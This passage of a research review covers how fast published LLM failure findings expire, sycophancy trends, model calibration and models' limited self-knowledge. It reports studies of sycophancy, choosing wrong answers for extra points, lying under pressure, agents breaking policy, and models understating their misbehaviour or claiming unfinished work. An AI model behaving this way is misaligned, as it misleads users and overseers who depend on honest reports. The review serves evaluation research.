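Queen and Zou report that within 15 months of publication, most of the claims had expired or substantially weakened. UA.News, relying on an account in *Nature*, puts the average life of the claims that expired at about 16 months. Models stopped overcomplicating simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the problem, while their disproportionate tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

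The 16-month average is a poor estimate of how long a new finding will last, because it leaves out the claims that had not expired by September 2026, which were more than half of the 50. A claim from late 2025 could enter the average only if it expired within a year. The average also depends on the fitted lines. The oldest model in the panel dates from July 2024, so if a claim from early 2023 expired within its first year, Queen and Zou could not directly observe when.

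In the study, 44% of the claims had expired, and those took more than a year on average. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary published the day after the study, overstates this result when it summarises the study as showing that most claims don't hold up "a few months after publication". Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, also says that claims last a few months, but he is referring to claims about quantitative performance. This is easier to defend, since a new model can change an exact score or a ranking without removing the underlying failure. Reiter doubts, for example, that a prompt which worked slightly better than another on GPT-4o will still do so on GPT-5.4.

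A finding has usually been true for a good while before it is published, because researchers have to test the model, write the paper and wait for reviewers. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, describes a paper that a journal published only three days after accepting it. Even so, the newest model tested was about 287 days old at publication. If a failure in that model lasted 16 months after publication, it would have lasted about 25 months from the model's release.

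Some delays are much longer. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) cites research on the ethics of AI therapy that used models such as GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku. Turner cites an April 2026 paper that found doctoral students better than generative AI at certain exam questions, but the only AI system it tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. Turner considers the study well designed and says it acknowledges this limit, but a reader who sees only the general conclusion could easily apply it to current models.

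### Invented references, then and now

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews and looked up each reference. They found that 55% of the cited works did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to a panel of recent models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, but some other models still did. Turner reads the results as showing that the leading models' rate of invented references is at or close to zero.

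This claim changes from weakened to expired when the rate of invented references falls below 11%, a fifth of 55%. It would count as expired for a model that invented one reference in ten, though researchers would still have to check that model's bibliography before using it.

The number of invented references in scientific papers rose sharply after language models came into wide use. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that at least 146,932 of those added in 2025 were hallucinated. Editors and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them.

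These results are compatible because, as with invented cases in court filings, the total also depends on how many people use models, and many people use older or weaker ones. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University quoted by UA.News, attributes the increase since 2023 to wider use of models, including older and weaker ones. Yin's figures also end in 2025, before the newest models in the retest came out.

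The retest measured only whether the cited works exist. When HalluHard's models could search the web, the more common problem was citing works that did not support the models' claims.

### Reasons the retest might exaggerate

Queen and Zou published the study on their own website on 2 November 2026, without peer review. Turner considers this an advantage because months of review would have made the results stale. But the lack of review also gives readers less assurance about the details, such as whether a straight-line trend fits a failure that disappeared suddenly with one generation of models.

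Famous test questions may be in a model's training data, as the one about "strawberry" apparently is, so a model can pass an old test without having improved at the task. Recent models are also familiar with research papers. When *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of papers that a conference had already decided on, the model named the correct first author in all 27 cases where it offered a name. Recalling an author doesn't show that a model remembers a test, but a widely cited paper's prompts often appear in its text and in articles about it.

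*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* avoids most of this problem in its main experiment by testing AI reviewers, with web access off, on conference submissions that had not yet been accepted or rejected. A retest of old claims could similarly add new questions of the same kind to the originals. If a model passed only the originals, memorisation would be the likely reason. For invented references, though, memory is part of the ability being tested, because a model that remembers more real papers can cite those instead of inventing one.

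A trend line can also hide models that still fail. Suppose the line for a claim is based on four recent models with relative effects of 0, 0, 0 and 0.6. Their average is 0.15, so the claim would expire, although one of the models still shows more than half of the original effect. Queen and Zou acknowledge that an effect can remain strong in individual models after a claim expires. Someone choosing a small, cheap model therefore needs the result for that specific model.

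The choice of claims probably matters most. Researchers cite a failure widely when it is large and surprising, but some large effects are partly due to luck or an odd prompt, and a repeat would then find a smaller effect even on the same model. Developers also have more reason to fix a failure that journalists write about. The failures in these 50 claims may therefore have faded faster than lesser-known ones. The differences between topics are also uncertain, because only 9 claims are about reasoning and 11 about sycophancy and deception.

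### Why sycophancy can rise and fall at once

Six of the eleven claims about sycophancy and deception are no longer true, but the tendency to praise whatever the user prefers has grown stronger. A model might now keep its answer to an arithmetic problem when the user objects, yet rate an essay more highly after the user says they like it.

Training is a plausible cause. Developers can penalise a model for abandoning a correct sum, but when they reward replies that people like, they may also reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that it praised any idea they had. Gubailovsky (2026), reporting on the study in Russian for TechInsider, notes that OpenAI admitted relying too heavily on users' immediate approval in training.

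*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, from July 2026, found no substantial trend, but it studied decisions, whereas the strengthened claim is about praise. The two can change separately. A new model might praise a business plan more warmly than its predecessor and still advise against it just as often. A combined score could also stay level while its parts move in opposite directions. If models went from abandoning 40% of correct answers to 20%, and from flattering 20% of essays to 40%, the average would be 30% both times. Readers therefore can't assess a claim that sycophancy is getting worse unless they know which behaviour it refers to.

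### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

A model's test score can change because of a change in what the model can do or in what it tends to do. This distinction was central to a 2023 dispute over *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which Zou also co-wrote. The paper compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its abstract, quoted in wiert.me's *Autumn 2023 research* (2024), reports mixed changes, including more formatting mistakes in code and worse instruction following in the June version. Many people took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

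Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the paper had measured behaviour rather than capability. The June version tended to wrap its programs in the formatting marks that chat windows use to display code. The test tried to run the whole reply, so the marks would make a correct program fail. Another test asked whether numbers were prime, and at first it used only primes. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% and one that always answers "not prime" would score 0%, although neither can do the task. A switch from the first habit to the second would look like a collapse in mathematical ability.

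The paper's results still mattered to anyone whose software ran GPT-4's programs automatically, because that software could break. Changing the prompt or stripping out the marks would solve that problem, but neither fix would have helped if the model had lost the ability to program.

If a model invents fewer references than an earlier report recorded, it may know more papers or be more willing to leave a reference blank. Both changes help the user, but the second is easier to undo, as Kalai and colleagues showed by telling a small GPT-5 model to guess. Rerunning the original test with an instruction to always answer would show how much of the improvement depends on the model's willingness to decline.

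Complaints that models deteriorate after release have continued. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, tested one of them by asking Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day with the same software settings. NinjaHawk chose questions the model sometimes got right, because in an initial screening of 2,336 questions it had got about 97% either always right or always wrong. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. The standard error of each change was 1.8 percentage points, so the fall in the last period could easily be chance. The results don't support complaints of a large decline, though they can't rule out one of up to about five points on these questions.

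### Running old tests on new models

A published failure would stay useful for longer if someone reran its test on each major release, because readers could see when the failure faded and whether it came back. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* uses "claim currency" to mean whether the evidence still supports a conclusion after models and the software around them have changed. A sentence such as "language models achieve 68%" presents one old result as if it applied to every current model. The paper recommends that researchers identify the exact system they tested, date each claim, note any changes to the system when a journal accepts the paper, and publish later results as new versions without overwriting the old ones.

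Some findings need retesting more often than others. A ranking of models may change with the next release, while a finding about how much students trust a chatbot can remain informative for much longer. Safety failures are worth testing for often, even after they seem to have disappeared, because a later change in training could bring them back.

The models in the original papers are often harder to test now than newer ones. Of the 15 models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), 10 were no longer available by 17 August 2026. Without the old model, researchers can't easily tell whether a failure has faded or their test differs from the original. Queen and Zou include reproduction checks for this reason, but such checks can establish less when the original model is missing. Saving the prompts, raw answers and scoring software during the first test would help.

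A rerun also can't fix a conclusion that the original data never supported. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* re-examined seven of its own claims and assumptions without collecting new data, and only one remained strongly supported.

### Old papers in a new model's training data

These delays affect what a model can learn about its own failures. Suppose that in December 2026 a user asks a model about its weaknesses, and the model's training data ends in January 2026. The data includes a January 2025 paper about a model released in March 2024. When the user asks, the paper is 23 months old and the model it describes is 33 months old. The data can't include test results for the new model, because that model didn't exist yet.

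The most famous failures are also likely to be overrepresented. People have had years to repeat that chatbots invent references and miscount letters, but only weeks to write about a weakness found just before the cutoff. If a model released in September 2026 listed all 50 retested claims as its own weaknesses and behaved as the trend lines predict, 22 entries would describe failures that had largely gone, 17 would exaggerate the problem, 3 would understate it, and 8 would still be about right.

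## Whether a model can tell when it will be wrong

Published tests measure how often models fail at a kind of task, and the models tested are often ones that people no longer use. Someone reading an answer needs to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. Developers of AI agents want an estimate before the agent starts a task, so that it can hand the task to a person if it is likely to fail.

Models readily estimate their own chance of success, but these estimates can be badly wrong. In *Blind Spots*, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 88% chance of completing one command-line task and then failed all 32 attempts. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, gave the same estimate, which was fair because it succeeded 26 times.

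### Three kinds of confidence

Testers can measure a model's confidence using the token probabilities it calculates. If a model puts 70% of its probability on "B" in a multiple-choice test, they can treat that as 70% confidence in B. This works less well for free text, because the model may split its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Companies also often withhold the token probabilities of their commercial models.

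When a user asks a model how sure it is of an answer, the model states a confidence, such as "90%". It generates this figure as text, and the figure need not match its token probabilities. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) compared the two in a small agent in three simulated environments. Before any special training, how evenly the model spread its probability over possible tokens was a better predictor of success than the percentage it wrote.

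A model can also state its confidence before it attempts a task, from the task alone. This estimate is the most useful kind for deciding whether to begin, but it is hard to measure in reasoning models, which can solve a short problem in their hidden reasoning before they give the estimate.

### Ranking tasks and estimating the odds

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates success from failure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen task the model will solve gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen task it will fail, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here is an invented example with four tasks:

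| Task | Stated chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Solved |
| B | 90% | Solved |
| C | 85% | Failed |
| D | 80% | Failed |

There are four ways to pair a solved task with a failed one (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D). The solved task has the higher confidence in every pair, so the AUROC is 1. But the model's average confidence is 87.5% and it solves only half the tasks, so it is overconfident by 37.5 percentage points. If the confidence figures for B and C were swapped, the AUROC would fall to 0.75 and the overconfidence would stay the same.

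Anyone with a record of the model's results could easily correct this kind of overconfidence by subtracting 37.5 points from each estimate, which would fix the average without changing how the tasks are ranked. A poor ranking is a worse problem because this adjustment can't be used to identify which tasks the model will fail.

The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The four estimates above score 0.34. A model that answered 50% every time would score 0.25, although its answers would not help anyone choose between tasks.

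### What post-training does to calibration

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to their answers were poorly calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with size. However, replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

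The researchers then had the models judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, they showed it the answer with the options "True" and "False" and measured the probability it assigned to "True". Without examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. With 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers rated above 50% were correct far more often than answers in general. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

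Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, then trained the model, through an added output, to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. The AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.62 on school mathematics and 0.61 on a story-completion test, where the model gave low estimates to everything. Its confidence fell on unfamiliar material, but too uniformly to help a user choose which answers to check. Training on more kinds of task raised the AUROC to 0.75 on mathematics and 0.85 on story completion, though this training included story completion.

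These results come mostly from pretrained models, with a favourable format, examples in the prompt or extra training. They don't show that a chatbot can give a reliable percentage when a user asks for one. In a brief test of models post-trained on human preferences, Kadavath and colleagues found very poor calibration, but dividing the models' raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities (a "temperature" of 2.5) largely fixed it on three tests. With two possible answers, this lowers 99% confidence to 86% without changing which answer is rated more likely. Post-training had apparently made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways this adjustment couldn't fix.

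*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found a similar pattern in three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through preference training, which was significantly miscalibrated. Training on examples penalises a model whose probabilities don't match the data, but the preference method does not.

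*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, which developers use to train reasoning models, also raises confidence and worsens overconfidence. But it also found that base models were already badly overconfident in mathematics, with an average gap of more than 30 points between confidence and accuracy. This seems to contradict the good calibration reported for base models elsewhere. Written reasoning may explain the difference. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* argues that a model is calibrated when it can, in effect, predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing, and that long written reasoning can disrupt this.

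The chat format may add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than base models, with or without the usual chat layout. It also proposed having a model rate the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once in the user's message. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models are significantly more confident in the answer when it appears as their own reply. A user who wants a second opinion may therefore do better to paste the answer into a new conversation than to ask "Are you sure?" in the old one.

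### Predicting success on coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured models' confidence before they attempted 1,140 Python tasks. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for the probability of solving each task in one attempt, and separately had the models attempt it. They warned in the prompt that a failure after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake". They switched off reasoning so that the models couldn't solve the task before estimating.

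Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks by their chance of success better than random guessing would. Newer and more capable models were not generally better at estimating their success rate or at ranking tasks. The Claude family was the exception. Its stronger models were less overconfident and ranked tasks better, as measured by AUROC, though most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

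A second experiment gave the estimates consequences. The researchers offered a model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task, paying 1 dollar for a correct program and costing 1 dollar for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. After each contract it accepted, it learned the result, and the whole history stayed in its context window. If its real chance of success is p, a contract is worth on average

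p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1 dollars

so it should accept when p is above 50%. Suppose its estimates are 30 points too high. It estimates 55% for a task on which its real chance is 25%, expects to gain 10 cents and accepts. On average it loses 50 cents. It makes this kind of mistake on every task with a real chance between 20% and 50%, even though its decision follows correctly from its estimate. With the four tasks in the earlier table, it would accept all of them, win twice, lose twice and earn nothing. If it lowered each estimate by 37.5 points, it would accept only A and B and earn 2 dollars.

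Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of success on any contract. They drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed, and used each of the 512 possible orders of success and failure once. A model would earn nothing on average by accepting every contract or by declining every contract, but 50 cents per contract if it predicted its successes and failures perfectly.

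Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline contracts, accepting only about half the time by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved greatly, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, even though they could see their earlier failures.

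The improvement came mainly from caution. The models' rankings got only slightly better, and their estimates fell much less than their acceptance rates. Their decisions fitted a rule of accepting only estimates above a cut-off, usually higher than 50%, which economists would call risk aversion. A strict cut-off can make up for inflated estimates. In the four-task example, accepting only estimates above 87% would select A and B without correcting the estimates. This works only if the model ranks tasks better than chance, since a model that declined contracts at random would still earn nothing. The tasks may have been easier to tell apart than real ones, because the selection left out tasks that some models could solve and others couldn't.

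### Confidence while the work is under way

An agent's estimates ought to improve as it works, because it can see whether the code runs and whether it has found the fault. For their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported fault in existing software. They allowed 70 tool calls per task and asked for a new estimate after each call. The system prompt told the agents that the researchers were judging their estimates, not their success.

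All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence quickly rose on tasks they would solve, which helped separate those tasks from the ones they would fail, but their confidence on the others slowly caught up. For several of these models, AUROC recovered when they were asked to reflect on the finished work. Most OpenAI models got somewhat better during the work at ranking tasks they would solve above tasks they would fail. The reasoning models did no better than the rest, which surprised the researchers.

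*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on 100 harder software tasks. A second agent running on the same model made the estimates, based on either the task before work began or the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted from finished code | AUROC before work | AUROC from finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
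| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code didn't help, and it may have made the ranking worse, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. In one case the model first gave itself a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. It raised that to 82% after reading the finished program, which looked plausible but failed.

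As tasks progressed, Opus 4.5's estimates moved in the opposite direction from those of the Sonnet models. Its average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. The drop was no use as a warning of failure, because confidence fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points). The two studies differed in their models, their tasks and how they obtained the estimates. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the task, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked an assessor to look for signs of confusion. That instruction could lower confidence in both good and bad work.

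Asking the assessor to find bugs before giving its estimate reduced the overconfidence. For a one-line fix that left out a necessary change elsewhere, the estimate was 85% with the ordinary instruction and 25% with the bug-finding one. Opus 4.5's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, again within the range of chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad programs by almost the same amount, so a simple statistical correction would have corrected the overconfidence better.

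### Overconfident agents and cautious answers

Models were still overconfident about agent work in late 2026. *Blind Spots* asked three models to estimate their chance of success before they attempted terminal tasks. On the easier of its two tests, GLM-5.2's estimates were 13 percentage points too high, and those of the two models with 9 billion parameters were 22 and 38 points too high. The two smaller models' Brier scores on this test were between 0.30 and 0.40, worse than if they had answered 50% every time. On the harder test, all three models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell.

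Results differ on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) had 15 models answer 200 private multiple-choice questions and state a probability with each answer. Some questions were unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, 0.103 each. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. Giving that figure for every answer would have scored 0.143, so its stated probabilities helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

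Other models did much worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing with a constant stated confidence of 25%. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, but one volunteer is weak evidence of how models compare with people. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people and 18 mostly older models, and most of the models fell well short of the human averages on tasks about monitoring their own thinking.

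A model's score on one confidence test is also a poor predictor of its score on another. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of eight models on one test, where it reported a confidence of only 10 in its guess at the number of New York subway stations. It had the worst score on another test, where it claimed 100% confidence on eleven of twelve facts, whether or not it had them right.

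### Knowing the question or knowing oneself

A model could give low confidence to hard questions and high confidence to easy ones just by recognising what language models in general find hard, without knowing anything about its own abilities. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate knowledge of general difficulty from self-knowledge. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question, yes or no, and then compared the models in pairs. If confidence reflects a model's own abilities, a model that says it can answer a question should do better on it than a model that says it can't.

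Models' predictions matched their own results barely better than they matched other models' results, and this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for some models being better overall. Claude's predictions, for example, matched Gemini's results about as well as Claude's own. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which questions were harder, but differed in how hard a question had to be before they predicted they would get it wrong. The apparent exception was mathematics, where the reasoning models had tried to solve the problem before replying.

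This undermines the practice of sending a question to whichever model is most confident. It doesn't rule out weaker self-knowledge, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish 60% confidence from 95%. Earlier, however, Kadavath and colleagues had trained predictors for two models of similar ability but different training data, and each predicted its own model's results somewhat better than the other's. Moran and Whiting also found that the models' reasoning about their confidence contained information that their yes-or-no answers didn't reflect. On three of their six tests, a simple statistical program using surface features of that reasoning predicted success better than a typical model's own answer.

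A model that relies on a question's surface features might become more or less confident when the question is reworded. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, asked four models to invent scientific and technical tasks that they could certainly do, and to confirm that they could do them. They then altered each task three times, by replacing technical terms with others from the same field, translating the instructions into German, French or Spanish, and changing the numbers by about 15%. The models could attempt the new task or declare it infeasible.

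Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 46% of the altered tasks infeasible, Mistral Large 58%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79% each. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had drawn their original confidence from memorised problems. The judgements were unstable, but the cause is less certain. The tasks were altered by another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which replaced terms in them, and changing numbers can make a consistent problem inconsistent. The researchers checked only a tenth of the altered tasks by hand. They also didn't measure whether the models could solve the originals, so some of the changed judgements might be corrections, or excessive caution about a task the model could do. The paper also measures how often judgements within a set of similar tasks disagree, but this measure is harder to trust because its overall figure for Claude is lower than the figure for each of the four fields that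 make it up.

### Training a model to give better estimates

Penalising wrong answers can teach a model when to decline, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. To teach it to state an accurate probability, developers can reward the number itself:

reward = 1 − (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the real chance of success is 30%. Stating 90% earns 0.43 on average, while stating 30% earns 0.79, the most that any answer can earn. A reward for correct answers alone gives no reason to prefer either number.

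Hathidara used this kind of reward to train a small agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, to predict at each step whether the whole task would succeed. On recorded attempts, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output did as well or better in two of the three environments, presumably because long attempts tend to fail.

When the agent trained on its own live attempts in a simulated household, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 points to under 12, and it completed as many tasks as before. It could then identify from the first step which tasks it would fail, so a developer could pass those tasks to a person. It was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

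Ordinary fine-tuning may also repair some of the damage from reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3 models further on their own reasoning, keeping only examples with correct answers. The resulting models had an average AUROC of 0.88 and a calibration error of about 3 points.

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to improve a model's self-knowledge without using reference answers. The model generates tasks meant to be feasible or infeasible for it, then judges the feasibility of each one eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority, so six out of eight earns 0.75. In Llama 3.1 8B, consistency between the tasks' intended feasibility and the model's later judgements rose from 33.6% to 43.1% over 25 rounds. The 28% gain the paper reports is relative to the starting figure. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 39.2% to 48.3%, and progress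 had nearly stopped by the end.

The reward depends on whether a model's answers agree, so a model that wrongly called a task feasible eight times would receive the full reward. Kale and Dhami noticed that their models had begun to generate very easy or needlessly complicated tasks that they could answer consistently, and added filters to remove them. They also ran an outside test of 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions, scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that are flagged. Llama's score rose from 56.1% to 63.1% and Qwen's from 62.2% to 68.3%. On the usual definition of F1, a program that flagged every question as unanswerable would score 66.7%.

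Kale and Dhami tested no models with more than 8 billion parameters. Larger models already make better estimates on some tasks, so they may gain less. A method that rewards consistency could also make their remaining errors harder to correct.

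## What a model's list of its own weaknesses describes

A model's list of its own weaknesses is harder to check than its stated confidence in one answer, because the list describes behavior across thousands of conversations that the model has no record of. How reliable the list is depends on what information the model had when writing it.

### Where the list can come from

Most of the material a model can use to list its own weaknesses is pretraining text about earlier models, so a list based on that text describes those earlier models.

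During post-training, developers can also teach a model how to describe its weaknesses. They may include example replies in which the assistant admits that it can make mistakes, or reward replies that sound modest. The resulting description could be accurate if the developer based it on tests of that model, but later training could change the model's behaviour.

Documents in the context window can be newer and more specific than the model's training data. If a user pastes in the model's system card, or the software finds it in a web search, the model can summarise the failures the developer reported. The list is then as good as the document, which the user could also read directly.

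The best source for such a list would be a record of the model's behaviour, such as a log of its past answers with the wrong ones marked. The model could then report that it got 12 of its last 40 questions about a programming language wrong. A deployed model normally has no such record, since any logs of its conversations stay with the company that runs it.

An ordinary chatbot without search has to rely on pretraining text and what post-training taught it when it lists its own weaknesses. Blandfort and Pawar point out that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. Whether a model can also detect a weakness by observing its internal processing is a separate question.

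### Turning self-description into a prediction

Blandfort and Pawar used nine behavioural evaluations to test whether models' self-descriptions match what they do. The evaluations cover knowledge, sycophancy, demographic bias, choosing wrong answers for extra points, lying under pressure and several kinds of misconduct by agents. They divided each evaluation into conditions and measured a rate for each condition. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on another.

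The researchers then described each condition to the model and asked in how many of 100 such situations it would act that way. They scored the model's estimates by correlation with the measured rates. A model that gave the same estimate for every condition scored 0.

The study had twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning. Their self-reports had an average correlation of only +0.04 with their behaviour. Some models denied the behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would give in to the user 0% of the time in every subject.

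The correlation rose to +0.19 when the researchers showed models their own measured rates on other conditions, and to +0.24 when they showed models the exact test questions. Even a correlation of +0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in behaviour.

### Asking the same question about AI in general

As with confidence in single answers, a model could predict its own behaviour just by knowing how language models in general behave. To separate this from self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar gave models the same information but asked about "capable AI agents in general". They also tested how well the other models' answers about themselves predicted each model's behaviour.

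| Information given | Model's answers about itself | Model's answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 could be chance, so asking about the model itself brought no detectable benefit. The +0.35 has an advantage because it averages several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors. Comparing one model at a time avoids this. With the exact questions, a model's answers about itself correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models.

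Models also have no special advantage in reading records of their own past behaviour, though the records are useful. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the twelve entries, read other models' records and predicted their behaviour better than they did from the same records (+0.28 against +0.19). In a further test, models gained nothing from reading their own record instead of another model's.

These controls matter most where models behave differently. On the knowledge test, the models mostly struggled with the same subjects, and only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to one model, so a generic answer could have been nearly perfect. The other models' measured scores predicted a model's strong and weak subjects with a correlation of +0.83, compared with only +0.06 for the model's own self-report. Someone who wants to know a chatbot's weak subjects would therefore learn much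 more from another model's test results than from asking the chatbot.

Other models' results don't help predict highly specific behaviour. In one evaluation, models played an airline's customer service agent while a simulated customer pressed them to break company policy. Self-report had a correlation of +0.01 with how often they broke it, and the other models' behaviour had a correlation of −0.09, so somebody has to test the model itself for a failure like this.

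The evidence doesn't completely rule out self-knowledge. A model's predictions from the exact questions still added a little information about its behavior after accounting for how other models behaved (a partial correlation of +0.12). Blandfort and Pawar caution that some of this may come from reading the questions well, which other models could also do.

### A flattering shift

Asking a model about itself did change its answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models given only a description of the evaluation made estimates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they had the exact questions. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, models given only a description rated themselves 7 points higher than AI agents in general.

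Models describe themselves more favorably than they describe AI in general, but the general answer isn't always closer to the truth. When models estimated how often they would choose a wrong answer for a higher score, their estimates for themselves were 2 points too low on average, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, asking about AI in general reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but the typical error was about the same size (27 points, compared with 25 for self-report).

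The two questions seem to elicit different kinds of answer. When asked what it would do, a model tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", and give a rate of exactly 0. When asked about a typical assistant, the same model may estimate a frequency and explain that such assistants give weight to a user's confidence. In 27% of paired answers to the same test question, the model gave 0 for itself and a higher figure for AI in general. The reverse happened in 3% of pairs.

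Models denied misbehaviour more strongly when it was described more explicitly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite initially predicted an average rate of 75% on the extra-points test, but its prediction fell to 0% when the description stated that this meant picking a wrong answer for points. If models list their weaknesses in the same way, they will readily include "I can make mistakes", which sounds modest, and tend to leave out "I sometimes claim to have finished work that I haven't".

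### Larger models and further training

Larger models did not give detectably better self-reports. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, the frontier models' correlation was 0.02 higher than that of the smaller models (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17). The study was small enough that it could have missed a modest improvement. Where the frontier models did predict their own behaviour better, they also predicted other models' behaviour better, so they had probably improved at judging how AI assistants behave in general.

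Developers could try to train a model to describe its own behaviour accurately, but the training can also change that behaviour. Suppose a model gives in to users 40% of the time, and its developers train it to state that figure. If the training also lowers the rate to 25%, the figure the model learned is out of date.

Blandfort and Pawar observed this problem when they fine-tuned four models on records of their own yes-or-no answers. The models became better at predicting their own tendency to agree, but that tendency also changed. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at +0.95 with its old behaviour and +0.85 with its new. Further rounds of measurement and training might close such a gap, though the researchers report only one round.

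The benefit was also narrow. In another experiment, training Llama 3.3 70B to predict features of its next reply, such as the second word, raised its accuracy on new prompts from 46% to 74% but hardly changed the correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour (+0.18 before and +0.19 after). A model's ability to predict a single reply appears to be separate from its ability to report how often it gives in to users.

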